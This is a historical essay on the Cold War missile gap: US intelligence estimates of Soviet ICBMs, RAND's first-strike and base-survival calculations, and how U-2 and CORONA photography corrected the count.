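The Soviet Union had only four launchers in 1961 because it had decided not to deploy its first ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, widely. The missile flew reliably, but it weighed about 500,000 pounds, and the CIA history describes it as twice the size of the American Atlas and Titan. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed enormous amounts of support equipment. Soviet leaders chose to wait for the SS-7, a smaller missile with fuel that crews could store on board.

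The Hyland panel had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6. The tests were continuing, and there was no sign of a second missile in development. The agencies made the same assumption in their 1960 estimates. Parkinson and Potter consider this assumption the major flaw of the February estimate, but they add that the continued testing was the strongest evidence anyone had.

The SS-6 tests were weaker evidence of a large missile deployment than they seemed, because the rocket was also the main booster for the Soviet space programme. Engineers would have kept testing it whether the armed forces wanted four launchers or 400. The panel's agenda for August 1959 included the question of whether many of the supposed ICBM tests were really meant to develop space vehicles.

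The agencies also had reason to think the missile would be hard to deploy. In August 1958 they thought its warhead might weigh either 2,000 or 5,000 pounds. According to the State Department text, they recognised that a missile large enough to carry either would cause serious logistical and operational problems, and that the heavier warhead would make these worse, so they judged that the warhead probably weighed 2,000 pounds. By the following year they had correctly raised the figure to 6,000. By their own earlier reasoning, the SS-6 would then be much harder to deploy and operate than they had assumed, but they still expected large numbers of them.

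### Factories and requirements

Analysts reused methods from their bomber estimates to extrapolate from one missile to a few hundred. Kaplan writes that by 1958 the Air Force had enough U-2 photographs to estimate the floor space of missile factories and repeat the calculation it had made for the Fili plant.

The February 1960 estimate depended on a similar calculation. The low end of its range assumed the output of one plant and the high end the output of two. The agencies had no direct evidence of how many missiles any plant was producing. That June a working group reviewed some 50 plants and correctly identified the places near Moscow where the test missiles and their engines probably came from, but the analysts still did not know whether any plant had gone on to build the missile in quantity.

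Factory capacity was also a poor guide to the number of launchers. In the February estimate, the agencies wrote that the main limits on the Soviet programme were the difficulty of rapidly building up production, "particularly of launching facilities", and of training the crews. If launch-site construction could not keep up with a plant's output, the extra missiles would have gone into storage.

The estimators also calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bombers, missiles and cities. They wrote in their foreword that they based their judgment of Soviet goals partly on these calculations. The same reasoning from supposed requirements had misled the agencies about bombers. The estimators warned that the results were very sensitive to two assumptions: how well Soviet missiles would perform, and how Soviet planners expected American forces to develop. For example,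 if Soviet planners trusted their missiles more than the Americans did, they would want fewer of them.

### Khrushchev's claims

Khrushchev encouraged the high figures. A speech he gave in April 1956 is usually read as saying that his country would soon have a missile able to reach any point in the world, and the CIA history treats it as the first open sign of a major ICBM programme. Late in 1958 a Soviet official claimed that ICBMs were in series production, and on 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of them. In November he said that a single factory had produced more than 250 in the past year.

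CIA analysts took the production claims seriously. That winter Roland Inlow, who headed the agency's guided missiles branch, reported only limited new evidence on Soviet ICBM development. But Parkinson and Potter found that his memorandum for the White House in January 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. So did a paper he wrote in June with Ed Proctor, the economist whose staff had used tail numbers to challenge the bomber estimates.

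Once the analysts had accepted that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, they were likely to misread the absence of launch sites. They would take it as a gap in American coverage, since the missiles had to be going somewhere, but it could also mean that production had never begun. Proctor had no missile serial numbers to check, and the main source for mass production was the Soviet government, which had an obvious interest in being believed.

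### What the Soviets could do and what they would do

In January 1960 the administration told Congress that the expected Soviet lead had largely disappeared. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, now said there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do.

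Dulles had to defend this on 29 January before a joint hearing of two Senate committees, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson. Johnson asked "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles repeatedly answered that the yardstick was only part of the explanation. He said the CIA now had more evidence and could see something of how the Soviet Union was planning its programme. The Soviets had made 15 of their 21 successful long-range test firings in 1959, at a measured and orderly pace, and probably had about ten operational missiles.

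The senators had good reasons to be suspicious. An official can make a threat look smaller by changing the question, even if nothing has changed in the Soviet Union. A government can change its intentions faster than an opponent can build missiles, so a forecast of intentions is a riskier basis for defence than a forecast of capacity. The new figures also depended on a reading of Khrushchev that some senators rejected. Dulles thought that Khrushchev expected to win without a war. Senator Henry Jackson replied that Khrushchev would start one if he could destroy his enemy and survive.

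Dulles could not settle the matter by showing the senators the evidence. When he said that the CIA did not know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch, Senator Symington asked whether he really did not know or did not want to say. Dulles answered that the sources were highly sensitive. According to Kaplan, nobody in Congress knew about the U-2 flights. The senators had seen one official figure replace another, and they had to trust the explanation given by the people who had produced both.

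A rough calculation suggests that Gates and Dulles each described part of the change. In 1958 the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles two or three years after its first ten. Counted from January 1960, the new date for the first ten, the same interval would have put the total at 500 between January 1962 and January 1963, up to a year later than before. That delay came from evidence, chiefly the slow tests. But the February 1960 estimate, according to Kaplan's figures, projected 500 missiles only around mid-1963. The further delay of six to eighteen months came mostly from estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build.

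The new question was better for predicting the Soviet force, but the answer was still far too high. The agencies did not clearly present both the largest force that the Soviet Union could have had and the force that it probably had. In a June 1961 footnote, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, asked for the two numbers as of that date to be shown side by side.

### Dissents and budgets

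The dissents followed the services' interests closely. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, gave the highest figures in all three estimates. The Army and Navy, its rivals for money, gave the lowest.

Almost every agency's estimate was too high because the agencies shared assumptions, above all about the SS-6. The services' budget interests can account for much of the difference between Program B and Program C, but they do not explain why the State Department and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, were also too high. In February 1960 the State Department favoured the high end of the agreed range for mid-1961, and in June 1961 its own range was above the one in the main text. At the CIA, Dulles's preferred figure for mid-1963 was more than four times the true one.

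The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, openly argued that the Soviet Union wanted more than a force for deterrence and pre-emptive attack. He thought it wanted enough military superiority to impose its will on the United States, or to destroy it as a world power with acceptable losses to itself. Anyone who sincerely held that view would expect more Soviet missiles. The view also best supported the Air Force's budget, and the documents cannot show whether the belief or the budget interest came first.

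Suspicion of bias gave officials a reason to ignore the dissent that was nearest the truth. Kaplan reports that most people in the CIA and the Air Force did not take the Army and Navy figures seriously. They assumed that the two services wanted to deny the Air Force its case for thousands of missiles. They also distrusted naval intelligence because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy may well have reached a better figure for bad reasons, but their colleagues rejected it because of who proposed it.

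### Looking for launch sites

After the Senate hearing, an angry Dulles ordered a new effort to find the missiles. The CIA had had the equivalent of only ten to twelve full-time analysts working on ICBM deployment. In April 1960 it set up a task force of about 30 under Proctor, with Inlow as his deputy.

The same month, an interagency working group finished reviewing about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have ICBM launchers, including sites on a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share. According to Parkinson and Potter, the group confirmed one site, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none as probable and four as possible, left twelve undetermined, and put the rest in the doubtful or negative categories.

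This was weak evidence against a large force as long as the U-2 had missed most of the country. Proctor and Inlow had a stronger argument, based on asking American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States and estimating from their answers what the Soviets would need to deploy 500. Inlow estimated that this would require numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. A single launch site might escape notice in a remote forest, but a workforce that size and its supplies were much less likely to leave no trace in any kind of intelligence.

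The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion and held that the agencies were missing critical evidence. According to Kaplan, some SAC officers went further and gave briefings meant to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. No search could refute this theory, because its supporters could treat photographs showing no missiles as evidence that the missiles were well hidden.

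When the agencies issued their estimate in August 1960, Proctor's task force had not finished its studies, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended in May. Neither side had the evidence to persuade the other, so they included their disagreement in the estimate.

### The British estimates

British estimates of the Soviet ICBM force between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate than American ones, although analysts in both countries worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence. Most of the difference must therefore have come from what the analysts assumed about Soviet plans.

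British assumptions seem to have happened to suit the Soviet ICBM programme but not the programmes for shorter-range missiles. A generally better method should have produced good estimates of both, but for most of the period British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Britain itself, were relatively poor. Those missiles should have been easier to judge because they were tested more often. According to the State Department text, the Soviet Union had test-fired its 700-mile missile about twice a month since 1955, but had fired only four to six ICBMs by the summer of 1958.

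### Were the estimates reasonable?

Bird and Bird call the American estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", though they also list biased analysis among the causes of the missile gap. Kaplan is harsher and writes that the first figures virtually appeared out of thin air.

Kaplan is right that in 1957 and 1958 the agencies had seen only a handful of test flights and no sign of production or deployment. But they said so, and they labelled the figure of 500 missiles as arbitrary. It was a defensible statement of what a large industrial country could do in three years. Using it as a forecast was unreasonable, but the agencies' wording made that easy to do.

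The estimate of February 1960 is harder to defend. The agencies could reasonably think that the Soviet Union would probably deploy a missile it was still testing, but they should have allowed for the possibility that it would not. They had found no operational site, they knew that the missile was large and awkward, and they had watched the test programme fall behind their expectations. An honest range would have started near zero, but their lowest figure for mid-1961 was 140 launchers, which they based on the supposed output of one factory.

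In June 1961, NIE 11-8-61 stated that the U.S. intelligence agencies could not tell why they had so little evidence of Soviet missile deployment. Either their coverage was limited and Soviet security was good, or the Soviet Union had deployed very few missiles. The Army and Navy accepted the second explanation and put the current force at "a few". The main text gave 50 to 100, a figure that made sense only if the first explanation was true. By September, new evidence had led the agencies to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

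## What the first-strike calculations did with the estimates

RAND's 1956 report R-290 was the most influential calculation of whether a surprise attack could disarm the United States. It appeared when the forecast number of Soviet bombers was near its peak and a year before the first successful Soviet ICBM test.

### RAND's attacks on paper

RAND's analysts planned attacks on SAC much as a Soviet staff might have done. They chose routes, altitudes and navigation points for forces of 56 to many hundreds of bombers, and allowed for winds. Then they calculated how much warning each base would get, how many aircraft could leave in that time, and what the bombs would do to the rest. They did this for SAC's 1956 force, on 29 bases in the United States, and for the force planned for 1961, on 55.

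| Year | Soviet attack | Warning | Result for SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 56 Bisons and Bears, nearly all flying singly | Almost none | 86 percent of bombers destroyed or damaged |
| 1956 | 148 bombers, about two-thirds of them an older type, the Bull | About 30 minutes on average | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
| 1961 | 500 Bisons and Bears on direct routes | About 4 hours | About half the aircraft survive, but only 12 percent take off ready for combat |
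| 1961 | 300 Bears flying around the northern radar line | Under an hour at more than half the bases | Slightly over 30 percent of bombers survive, few of them ready for combat |
| 1961 | 250 ICBMs arriving together | Too little to use | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |

The results for 1961 depended on SAC's readiness as well as on Soviet numbers. For the attack by 300 Bears, the table assumes that SAC had no aircraft on alert. If a third of the force could take off within 15 minutes, almost all of that third would survive, but if it needed an hour, at most 15 percent of SAC would survive ready for combat.

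RAND's analysts did not want their conclusions to depend on exaggerating Soviet strength. They said they had assumed Soviet forces no larger than those in the intelligence estimates, and usually smaller. They thought this favored the American side, because past estimates had understated Soviet progress with nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them.

The hypothetical attacks by 500 heavy bombers in 1961 and by 300 Bears each used about three times as many bombers of those types as Long-Range Aviation ever had. Even so, the figure of 500 looked cautious beside the agencies' forecast of 700 for mid-1959.

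But the Soviet Union may well have had enough aircraft for the 56-bomber raid. The agencies counted about 75 in early 1956. RAND's calculation assigned two bombers to nearly every SAC base, and one bomb could destroy all 65 aircraft parked at a base. RAND concluded that an effective Soviet attack did not require a large force of long-range bombers.

That raid required most of the Soviet heavy bombers to be working at once, and their crews to find distant bases in the dark without anyone raising the alarm. RAND thought this was possible, since only three of the 56 would enter radar cover early enough to give any part of SAC usable warning. It also calculated what would happen if SAC had four hours' warning of the larger 1956 raid. Most of SAC's aircraft would escape, but at most 12 percent would be ready for combat, and a second wave of 100 Bulls could attack the airfields where the others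 had landed.

RAND calculated what Soviet forces might be able to do, but it did not believe an attack was imminent. Its analysts noted that Soviet leaders would also weigh the risks of attacking against their other choices.

### What one missile could do to a base

An inaccurate missile could still destroy parked aircraft. RAND expected an early Soviet ICBM to carry a one-megaton warhead and to have a circular error probable (CEP) of about five nautical miles, meaning half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. An airburst of that size would disable an unsheltered bomber up to about 4.3 nautical miles away.

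If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a missile lands within a distance R of its target is 1 − (1/2)<sup>(R/CEP)²</sup>. With an R of 4.3 and a CEP of 5, this is about 0.4, which matches RAND's figure for each missile that reached the target area.

RAND assumed that somewhat less than half of the 250 missiles would launch and fly properly, which leaves about two for each of 55 bases. If the aircraft at a base had a 0.6 chance of escaping each missile, they had a 0.36 chance of escaping both. This simple calculation gives damage to 64 percent of the force, close to RAND's figure of 70 percent. RAND had also tested its method by simulating random bomb drops on the layouts of real bases.

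Better accuracy would greatly reduce the number of missiles needed. With a CEP of two miles, the same formula gives one arriving missile a 96 percent chance of disabling the aircraft. RAND calculated that fewer than 100 improved Soviet missiles, fired in a salvo, could destroy almost all of SAC.

This calculation does not use the number of American missiles, which is why RAND saw no point in matching the Soviet Union weapon for weapon. But the calculation still depends on a count of Soviet missiles.

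A first-strike calculation also needs an assumption about warning time. The Air Force hoped for 15 minutes, but RAND thought SAC could not rely on that. The Soviet Union could jam the radars, meteor trails could confuse them, and a missile fired on a low path from the nearest Soviet territory could reach some bases in 15 minutes or less.

RAND proposed a cheap addition, a network of detectors that would alert every base as soon as a bomb exploded at any of them. If the Soviet missiles arrived at different times, the first explosions would warn the bases not yet hit. To prevent this, Soviet crews would have to prepare their missiles, hold them ready and fire them together, which would take more launch sites than a slower attack.

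### Shelters that reduced the importance of the count

RAND's main answer to the ICBM was to put bombers in concrete shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch (psi). RAND calculated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 missiles of the early type to destroy 80 percent of a sheltered force, compared with 250 for an unprotected one. If about half of the 16,800 reached their targets, about 150 would hit each base. This implies that each arriving missile had only about a 1 percent chance of destroying a sheltered bomber, down from 40 percent for a bomber in the open.

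Such shelters would have protected SAC against ICBMs under any of the later American estimates. In August 1960 the highest forecast was the Air Force's 700 missiles for mid-1963, about 4 percent of the number RAND thought necessary. More accurate missiles with larger warheads would have reduced the margin, but RAND found that 200-psi shelters still gave quite good protection against a five-megaton warhead with a CEP of two miles.

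Shelters alone were not enough. A bomber could drop a large bomb accurately enough to destroy a shelter, and fallout from a missile attack might keep SAC's aircraft inside until the bombers came. RAND therefore combined shelters with better radar cover, faster take-off and many airfields where aircraft could refuel after escaping. It called each group of measures necessary but not sufficient on its own.

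RAND's full programme would cost about $3.4 billion over six years, or roughly 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defences. RAND compared this with spending the same money on 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, which would raise the number of bases that Soviet missiles had to attack from 55 to only 61. With no aircraft on alert, the bombers that survived a joint attack by 250 ICBMs and 300 Bears could destroy at most 8 percent of their targets in Soviet cities. With RAND's programme, more than 80 percent of the bombers would survive a similar attack.

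### The Gaither panel

In November 1957 a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report on nuclear attack and defence. It became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND. The panel warned that Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy almost all of SAC by 1959 if the United States kept to its existing programmes. RAND had not expected the Soviet Union to have ICBMs until 1960 or 1961.

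The panel closely followed RAND's recommendations for SAC. It asked for earlier missile warning, faster take-off, wider dispersal of aircraft, and shelters able to withstand 100 to 200 psi. But it also wanted to increase the planned American force of Atlas and Titan ICBMs from 80 to 600. RAND had taken no position on the size of the American force, and had argued only that the country should protect whatever force it bought.

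More missiles could help SAC retaliate if enough of them survived an attack, but buying more did not guarantee that enough would survive. RAND had examined a planned force of 120 American ICBMs, grouped in three complexes without shelters. It found that 24 Soviet missiles could be expected to destroy 80 percent of the ICBMs, and that 12 bombers could destroy all of them if the bombers reached their targets. By mid-1962 the Soviet Union actually had more than 24 launchers.

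### *The Delicate Balance of Terror*

Most of RAND's numbers were secret, but the argument soon reached the public. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) challenged the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. He argued that a second-strike force would be much harder to keep in the 1960s than most people supposed.

Wohlstetter disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with 10,000 missiles. He replied that the bombers would first have to survive an attack. He calculated that if each stood in a very strong shelter at a separate place, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack that large.

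Another journalist, Joseph Alsop, was optimistic because he thought a Soviet attacker would have to hit at least 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries, which would take thousands of coordinated sorties or missile firings. Wohlstetter answered that Alsop had overstated the number of bases more than tenfold, but credited him with showing that relative numbers mattered.

In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles. It had to:

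- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the attack;
- receive an order to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get through the air defences;
- destroy targets that might have their own protection.

A force can fail badly without being very weak at any single hurdle. For example, if each bomber had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the force would succeed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

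Wohlstetter also rejected the idea that uncertainty would make an attack too risky for a Soviet attacker, and warned readers "not to confuse our uncertainty with his". He argued that Soviet planners could study the United States, an open country, choose the time of attack and know the state of their own missiles. Even if American planners did not know how many missiles the Soviets had or how accurate they were, that would not deter Soviet planners, who did know.

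This is a good argument against finding comfort in American ignorance, but it does not show that the Soviet Union had enough missiles. Wohlstetter expected a vast increase in the attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and he thought the United States might be unable to deter it at critical times in the 1960s. His warning about those years depended on large Soviet forces, although his general point about second strikes did not require a high missile forecast.

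### A test for instability

By late 1958 American experts were preparing for talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva on how to prevent surprise attacks. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation. *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958), a top-secret paper dated 29 October and now in the National Security Archive, set out a numerical test for whether a pair of nuclear forces was stable. It defined a situation as unstable when either country finds it in its national interest to attack the other by surprise.

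They assumed that a rational attacker would strike only if it expected to inflict at least a chosen level of damage on the enemy and to keep the damage from retaliation below a level it could tolerate. They set "critical" damage at the death of 20 percent of a country's urban population and "lethal" damage at 50 percent, and admitted that these thresholds were quite arbitrary.

The test has to cover an attack by each country. Suppose an American attack would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate effectively, while a Soviet attack would bring unacceptable damage in return. The Soviet Union then has no direct reason to strike first, but it has reason to fear an American strike. McRae and colleagues considered this unstable, because fear might lead Soviet leaders to accept more damage than they otherwise would, or to build up their forces in secret. In the worst case, each country could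 disarm the other by attacking first.

They then calculated outcomes for forces of 100, 200, 400 and 800 missiles on each side. The attacker fired at the other country's missile bases, holding back enough, if necessary, to cause critical damage to that country's cities. The defender fired its surviving missiles at the attacker's cities. In the version most favourable to the attacker, the defender could not fire until the last attacking missile had landed.

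McRae and colleagues found that the number of missiles mattered much less than how strong each country's bases were and how accurate and powerful the missiles were. The study was not designed to test whether a missile gap mattered, because it always gave both countries the same number of missiles. Every base held three missiles, so an attacker had about three for every enemy base whether each country had 100 missiles or 800. But when Soviet missiles were aimed at a fixed number of SAC bases, a higher Soviet count meant more missiles for each base.

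The study also assumed that each side knew exactly where the other's bases were. According to the study, however, a country could secretly deploy enough missiles to do critical damage, and these would be safe from a first strike because the enemy would not know where to aim. Inspectors who found the missiles might make the situation less stable by revealing their locations to the enemy.

McRae and colleagues recognised that their model needed estimates of enemy forces and proposed using it to study the effects of errors in those estimates. On 12 November they followed with a second paper, in which they applied the test to mixed forces and to the American and Soviet positions in 1962.

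### Fifty bases and five missile counts

A simple hypothetical example, which leaves out bombers, alert and warning, shows how strongly the result could depend on the Soviet missile count. Suppose SAC has 50 bases, each Soviet missile has a 0.5 chance of destroying the base it is aimed at, and Soviet planners spread their missiles as evenly as they can. The chance that a base survives n missiles aimed at it is then (1/2)<sup>n</sup>.

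With 140 missiles, for instance, 40 bases receive three missiles each and ten receive two. The expected number of surviving bases is 40 × 0.125 + 10 × 0.25, or 7.5. The table gives the results for five counts of the Soviet force. The last column repeats the calculation with a probability of 0.18, which is close to RAND's assumptions for the early ICBM of about a 0.45 chance that the missile arrives and a 0.4 chance that it disables the aircraft if it does.

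| Soviet missiles | Source of the number | Bases left, probability 0.5 | Bases left, probability 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Actual launchers in mid-1961 | 48 | 49 |
| 25 | Upper end of the September 1961 estimate | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| 50 | Army and Navy forecast for mid-1961, made in August 1960 | 25 | 41 |
| 140 | Lower end of the main forecast for mid-1961, made in February 1960 | 7.5 | 29 |
| 200 | Upper end of the same forecast | about 3 | 23 |

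By the same formula with the higher probability, the real Soviet force of four would have left SAC almost untouched, while the 200 the agencies had forecast would have destroyed 47 of its 50 bases. An official who used the real number could have waited through a false alarm without much fear, but one who used the forecast would have expected to lose nearly all the bases by waiting too long.

With the lower probability, even 200 missiles leave almost half the bases intact. Two analysts could accept the same missile count and still disagree about whether SAC was in danger, because even a large force could disarm SAC only if its missiles worked well enough.

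The number of surviving bases is also not enough to tell whether SAC could still deter an attack. SAC had 1,528 bombers in 1957, about 30 for each of 50 bases, so three surviving bases might hold 90. Many would not be ready to fly, and Soviet defences would shoot down some of the rest. But McRae and colleagues calculated that as few as ten very powerful and accurate missiles could kill 20 percent of the Soviet urban population. If the bombers' weapons had a similar effect, a small fraction of the 90 might be enough.

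NIE 11-8-60, the August 1960 estimate, contained three competing forecasts of the Soviet missile programme. The agencies worked out when each projected programme would begin to threaten SAC's bases, so their disagreement about the number of missiles also gave them different dates for the threat.

Suppose, in the example, that the threat becomes serious at 140 missiles, when fewer than eight of the 50 bases would survive, and that the Soviet force grows at a constant rate between the estimate's forecasts. The Soviet Union would then reach 140 missiles in early 1961 under the Air Force's Program B, sometime in 1961 under Dulles's Program A, and in the autumn of 1962 under the Army and Navy's Program C. These rough dates come from the example's assumptions, not from the estimate itself. The real Soviet force had only 91 launchers by mid-1963.

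A difference of a year and a half could change which protective measures seemed worth taking. RAND had warned that its programme would bring no substantial improvement until three years after a decision to adopt it. A government that began in August 1960 would therefore be too late under all three forecasts, and might prefer emergency measures. It still had time for RAND's programme against the force that the Soviet Union actually built.

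### Was the missile count beside the point?

Kaplan objects that RAND's calculations depended on missile forces much larger than some agencies expected. He writes that RAND's cautious cases used 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs, whereas the Army and Navy came to expect only 50 in mid-1961. R-290 described attacks with 250 and 500 missiles in detail, but it also included a graph of the damage from smaller salvos, so its readers did not have to assume 250.

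Under RAND's assumptions about reliability and accuracy, an attack with 50 missiles instead of 250 would have put about nine of 55 bases out of action. That would still have been a terrible attack, but it would have left more than 80 percent of the bases.

Wohlstetter argued that comparing totals was a mistake. The phrase "missile gap" implied that the United States would be safe if it had as many missiles as the Soviet Union. He thought it mattered more how much of the American force could still retaliate after an attack. On that view, unprotected bases were a weakness under any plausible estimate of Soviet forces.

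The example supports his first point. Doubling the number of American missiles would not change any figure in the table, because the formula contains only Soviet missiles and American bases. If the new missiles stood unprotected at the same 50 bases, a Soviet attack that destroyed the bases would destroy the missiles too.

He also has a good case on the second point if "plausible" means plausible to the people who had to decide. The lowest of the three August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 was 50 missiles, and in the example a force that size destroys half the bases if its missiles are fairly good. Before the missiles arrived, SAC's bases were exposed to bombers, and RAND's 56-bomber raid did not depend on an exaggerated count of Soviet forces. Since protection cost about 5 percent of the budget and took years to build, it made sense to start before anyone had a reliable count.

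But four missiles could not have disarmed SAC, however poorly it had protected its bases. Even if all four had worked perfectly, 46 of the 50 bases in the example would have survived. To destroy more in 1961, Soviet planners would have had to rely on bombers, which took hours to arrive, and by that year SAC kept a third of its own bombers on ground alert. Wohlstetter was right that the bases needed protection, but whether they were in immediate danger from missiles depended on how many the Soviets had.

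## How photographs and an agent corrected the missile count

In June 1961 the agencies did not know whether they had missed the Soviet missile sites or there were hardly any to find. Analysts could confirm a launch site from one clear photograph, but ruling out a large force meant proving a negative, which no single photograph of empty forest could do. Bird and Bird write that nobody recognised this difference at the time, though the wording of the June estimate suggests that some estimators had begun to.

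The analysts had little other evidence about missiles. According to an annex to the June estimate, CIA (1961), they counted Soviet bombers mainly from good information about production and air force units. For missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence, such as what they knew of Soviet military thinking, and the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

### What the U-2 could cover

The U-2 worked well when analysts could guess where a target was. On 5 August 1957, a pilot looking for a suspected test range followed a railway line through Kazakhstan and photographed the range in the distance. The CIA had no name for the place until one of its photo interpreters found a small community there called Tyuratam on a German wartime map (Schultz, McDonald and Widlake, 2012, in *National Reconnaissance*). A second U-2 flew directly over the range on 28 August, two days after the Soviet Union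 announced its first successful ICBM test.

Launch sites elsewhere were much harder to find. Analysts expected them to be near railways, because only trains could move such large missiles, but the rail network was huge. President Eisenhower also stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months during the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. According to Kaplan, by the end of 1959 the U-2 had still not reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where analysts suspected the Soviet Union was preparing its first operational ICBMs.

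The agencies had no photographs of most of the likely areas, so they went back over the reports they already had. The April 1960 review of suspected sites had confirmed only the Tyuratam test range, and a second, longer review that autumn reached the same result. Neither could show what was in the areas nobody had photographed. A member of the second review from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, described it in a memoir, *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. The group met almost daily and went through all the evidence on about six places a day. An Air Force officer chaired it, so the Air Force had little ground to complain that the reviewers had ignored its evidence.

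Francis Gary Powers's flight of 1 May 1960 was meant to fill some of the gaps. His targets included Tyuratam, Plesetsk and another suspected site at Yur'ya. According to Schultz and colleagues, the timing mattered because the sun's angle allowed useful pictures of the key sites only between May and July. Soviet air defences shot him down four and a half hours into the flight, and Eisenhower ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

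Parkinson and Potter believe that Powers's mission would have identified launch facilities at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. They also think pictures of Yur'ya and a new launch area at Tyuratam could have revealed that the Soviet Union was preparing a second type of ICBM. The agencies would then have had reason to doubt their assumption that it would deploy the SS-6 widely. This may be too optimistic, because analysts later concluded that work at Yur'ya and the new Tyuratam area had begun only around the autumn of 1959. Powers might have photographed little more than clearings and excavations there.

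### A camera in orbit

CORONA was a secret programme of photographic satellites, which the government publicly called Discoverer and presented as scientific research. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958.

Each satellite followed an orbit that passed near both poles. The first ones flew about 100 miles up, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Corona (satellite)*. The Earth turned about 22 degrees during each orbit of roughly an hour and a half, so the next pass crossed the Soviet Union several hundred miles further west. The camera swept from side to side across the ground, while film ran from a supply cassette, past the lens and onto a reel inside a capsule. After the last pictures, the capsule separated, fired a small rocket to slow itself and fell into the atmosphere. It came down by parachute over the Pacific, where an aircraft trailing a hook could catch it in mid-air.

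The satellite flew more than six times as high as a U-2, so it could photograph much more ground but in far less detail. The first cameras could distinguish only objects about 40 feet across or larger. They could not have shown what kind of missile stood on a pad, but a launch complex was much bigger. At Yur'ya, for instance, each pair of pads was three or four nautical miles from the next, and the complex had its own railway spur.

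The programme had more than a dozen failures before it worked. On 10 August 1960 Discoverer XIII made a successful test flight without a camera. A week later Discoverer XIV carried a camera and 20 pounds of film, and photographed more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, nearly a fifth of the country. Bird and Bird report that the mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The photographs showed no direct evidence of ICBM deployment.

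The next successful mission, in December 1960, brought back the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site. Ed Proctor's task force at the CIA then studied whether an installation at Plesetsk was such a site, but the pictures were not clear enough to tell. Better photographs followed in June and July 1961, and by September interpreters had identified three ICBM complexes with confidence. These were Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, several hundred miles northeast of Moscow, and Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. The interpreters thought Kostroma, closer to Moscow, was possibly a fourth.

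The interpreters recognised these places by comparing them with the test range at Tyuratam. The range had two massive launch areas where trains brought the SS-6 to the pad, and a newer, simpler one, Area C, with two pads that trucks could serve. The pads in the field looked like those at Area C. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had designed them for a smaller missile that was still in testing, so most of the launchers in the photographs probably could not yet fire anything.

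### How much empty ground was enough

Most of the suspected areas turned out to contain no ICBM complexes. The strength of such evidence depends on how much of the country the photographs cover. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten launch sites, scattered at random over the areas where ICBMs were likely, and 30 percent of those areas had been photographed clearly. Each site would have a 0.7 chance of lying outside the photographs, so the chance of seeing none of the ten would be 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent. With only three sites, it would be 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34 percent.

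| Sites that exist | Chance of seeing none, 10% covered | 30% covered | 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 13% |
| 6 | 53% | 12% | 2% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

Finding no missile sites in part of an area can therefore make a large force very unlikely while leaving a small one possible. Suppose an analyst initially thinks ten sites are five times as likely as three, then sees 30 percent of the area and finds none. The analyst should now think three sites are more than twice as likely as ten.

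Bird and Bird are technically right that only full coverage of all potential launch sites would have been proof, but American leaders did not need that much certainty. Three undiscovered sites could not have disarmed SAC, so it was enough to show that there were not 20 or 30.

The calculation assumes that interpreters would recognise every site in a clear photograph. If they missed half of them, 30 percent coverage would be equivalent to only 15 percent, and the chance of seeing none of ten sites would rise to about 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that each site's chance of being photographed was independent of the others'. But cloud could hide one region on mission after mission, and if most of the sites were there, the satellites would miss them together.

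### The explosion at Tyuratam

The photographs could not show why the Soviet Union kept testing an ICBM for three years but hardly deployed it. Part of the explanation was an accident on 24 October 1960, when a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first flight.

The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. Moscow Radio announced the next day that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the recently formed Strategic Rocket Forces, had died in an air crash. Parkinson and Potter describe how American analysts worked out what had happened. An unusual number of aircraft flew to Tyuratam from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, which had a missile development centre, and the range then launched nothing for three months. Agents later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of officials and range staff.

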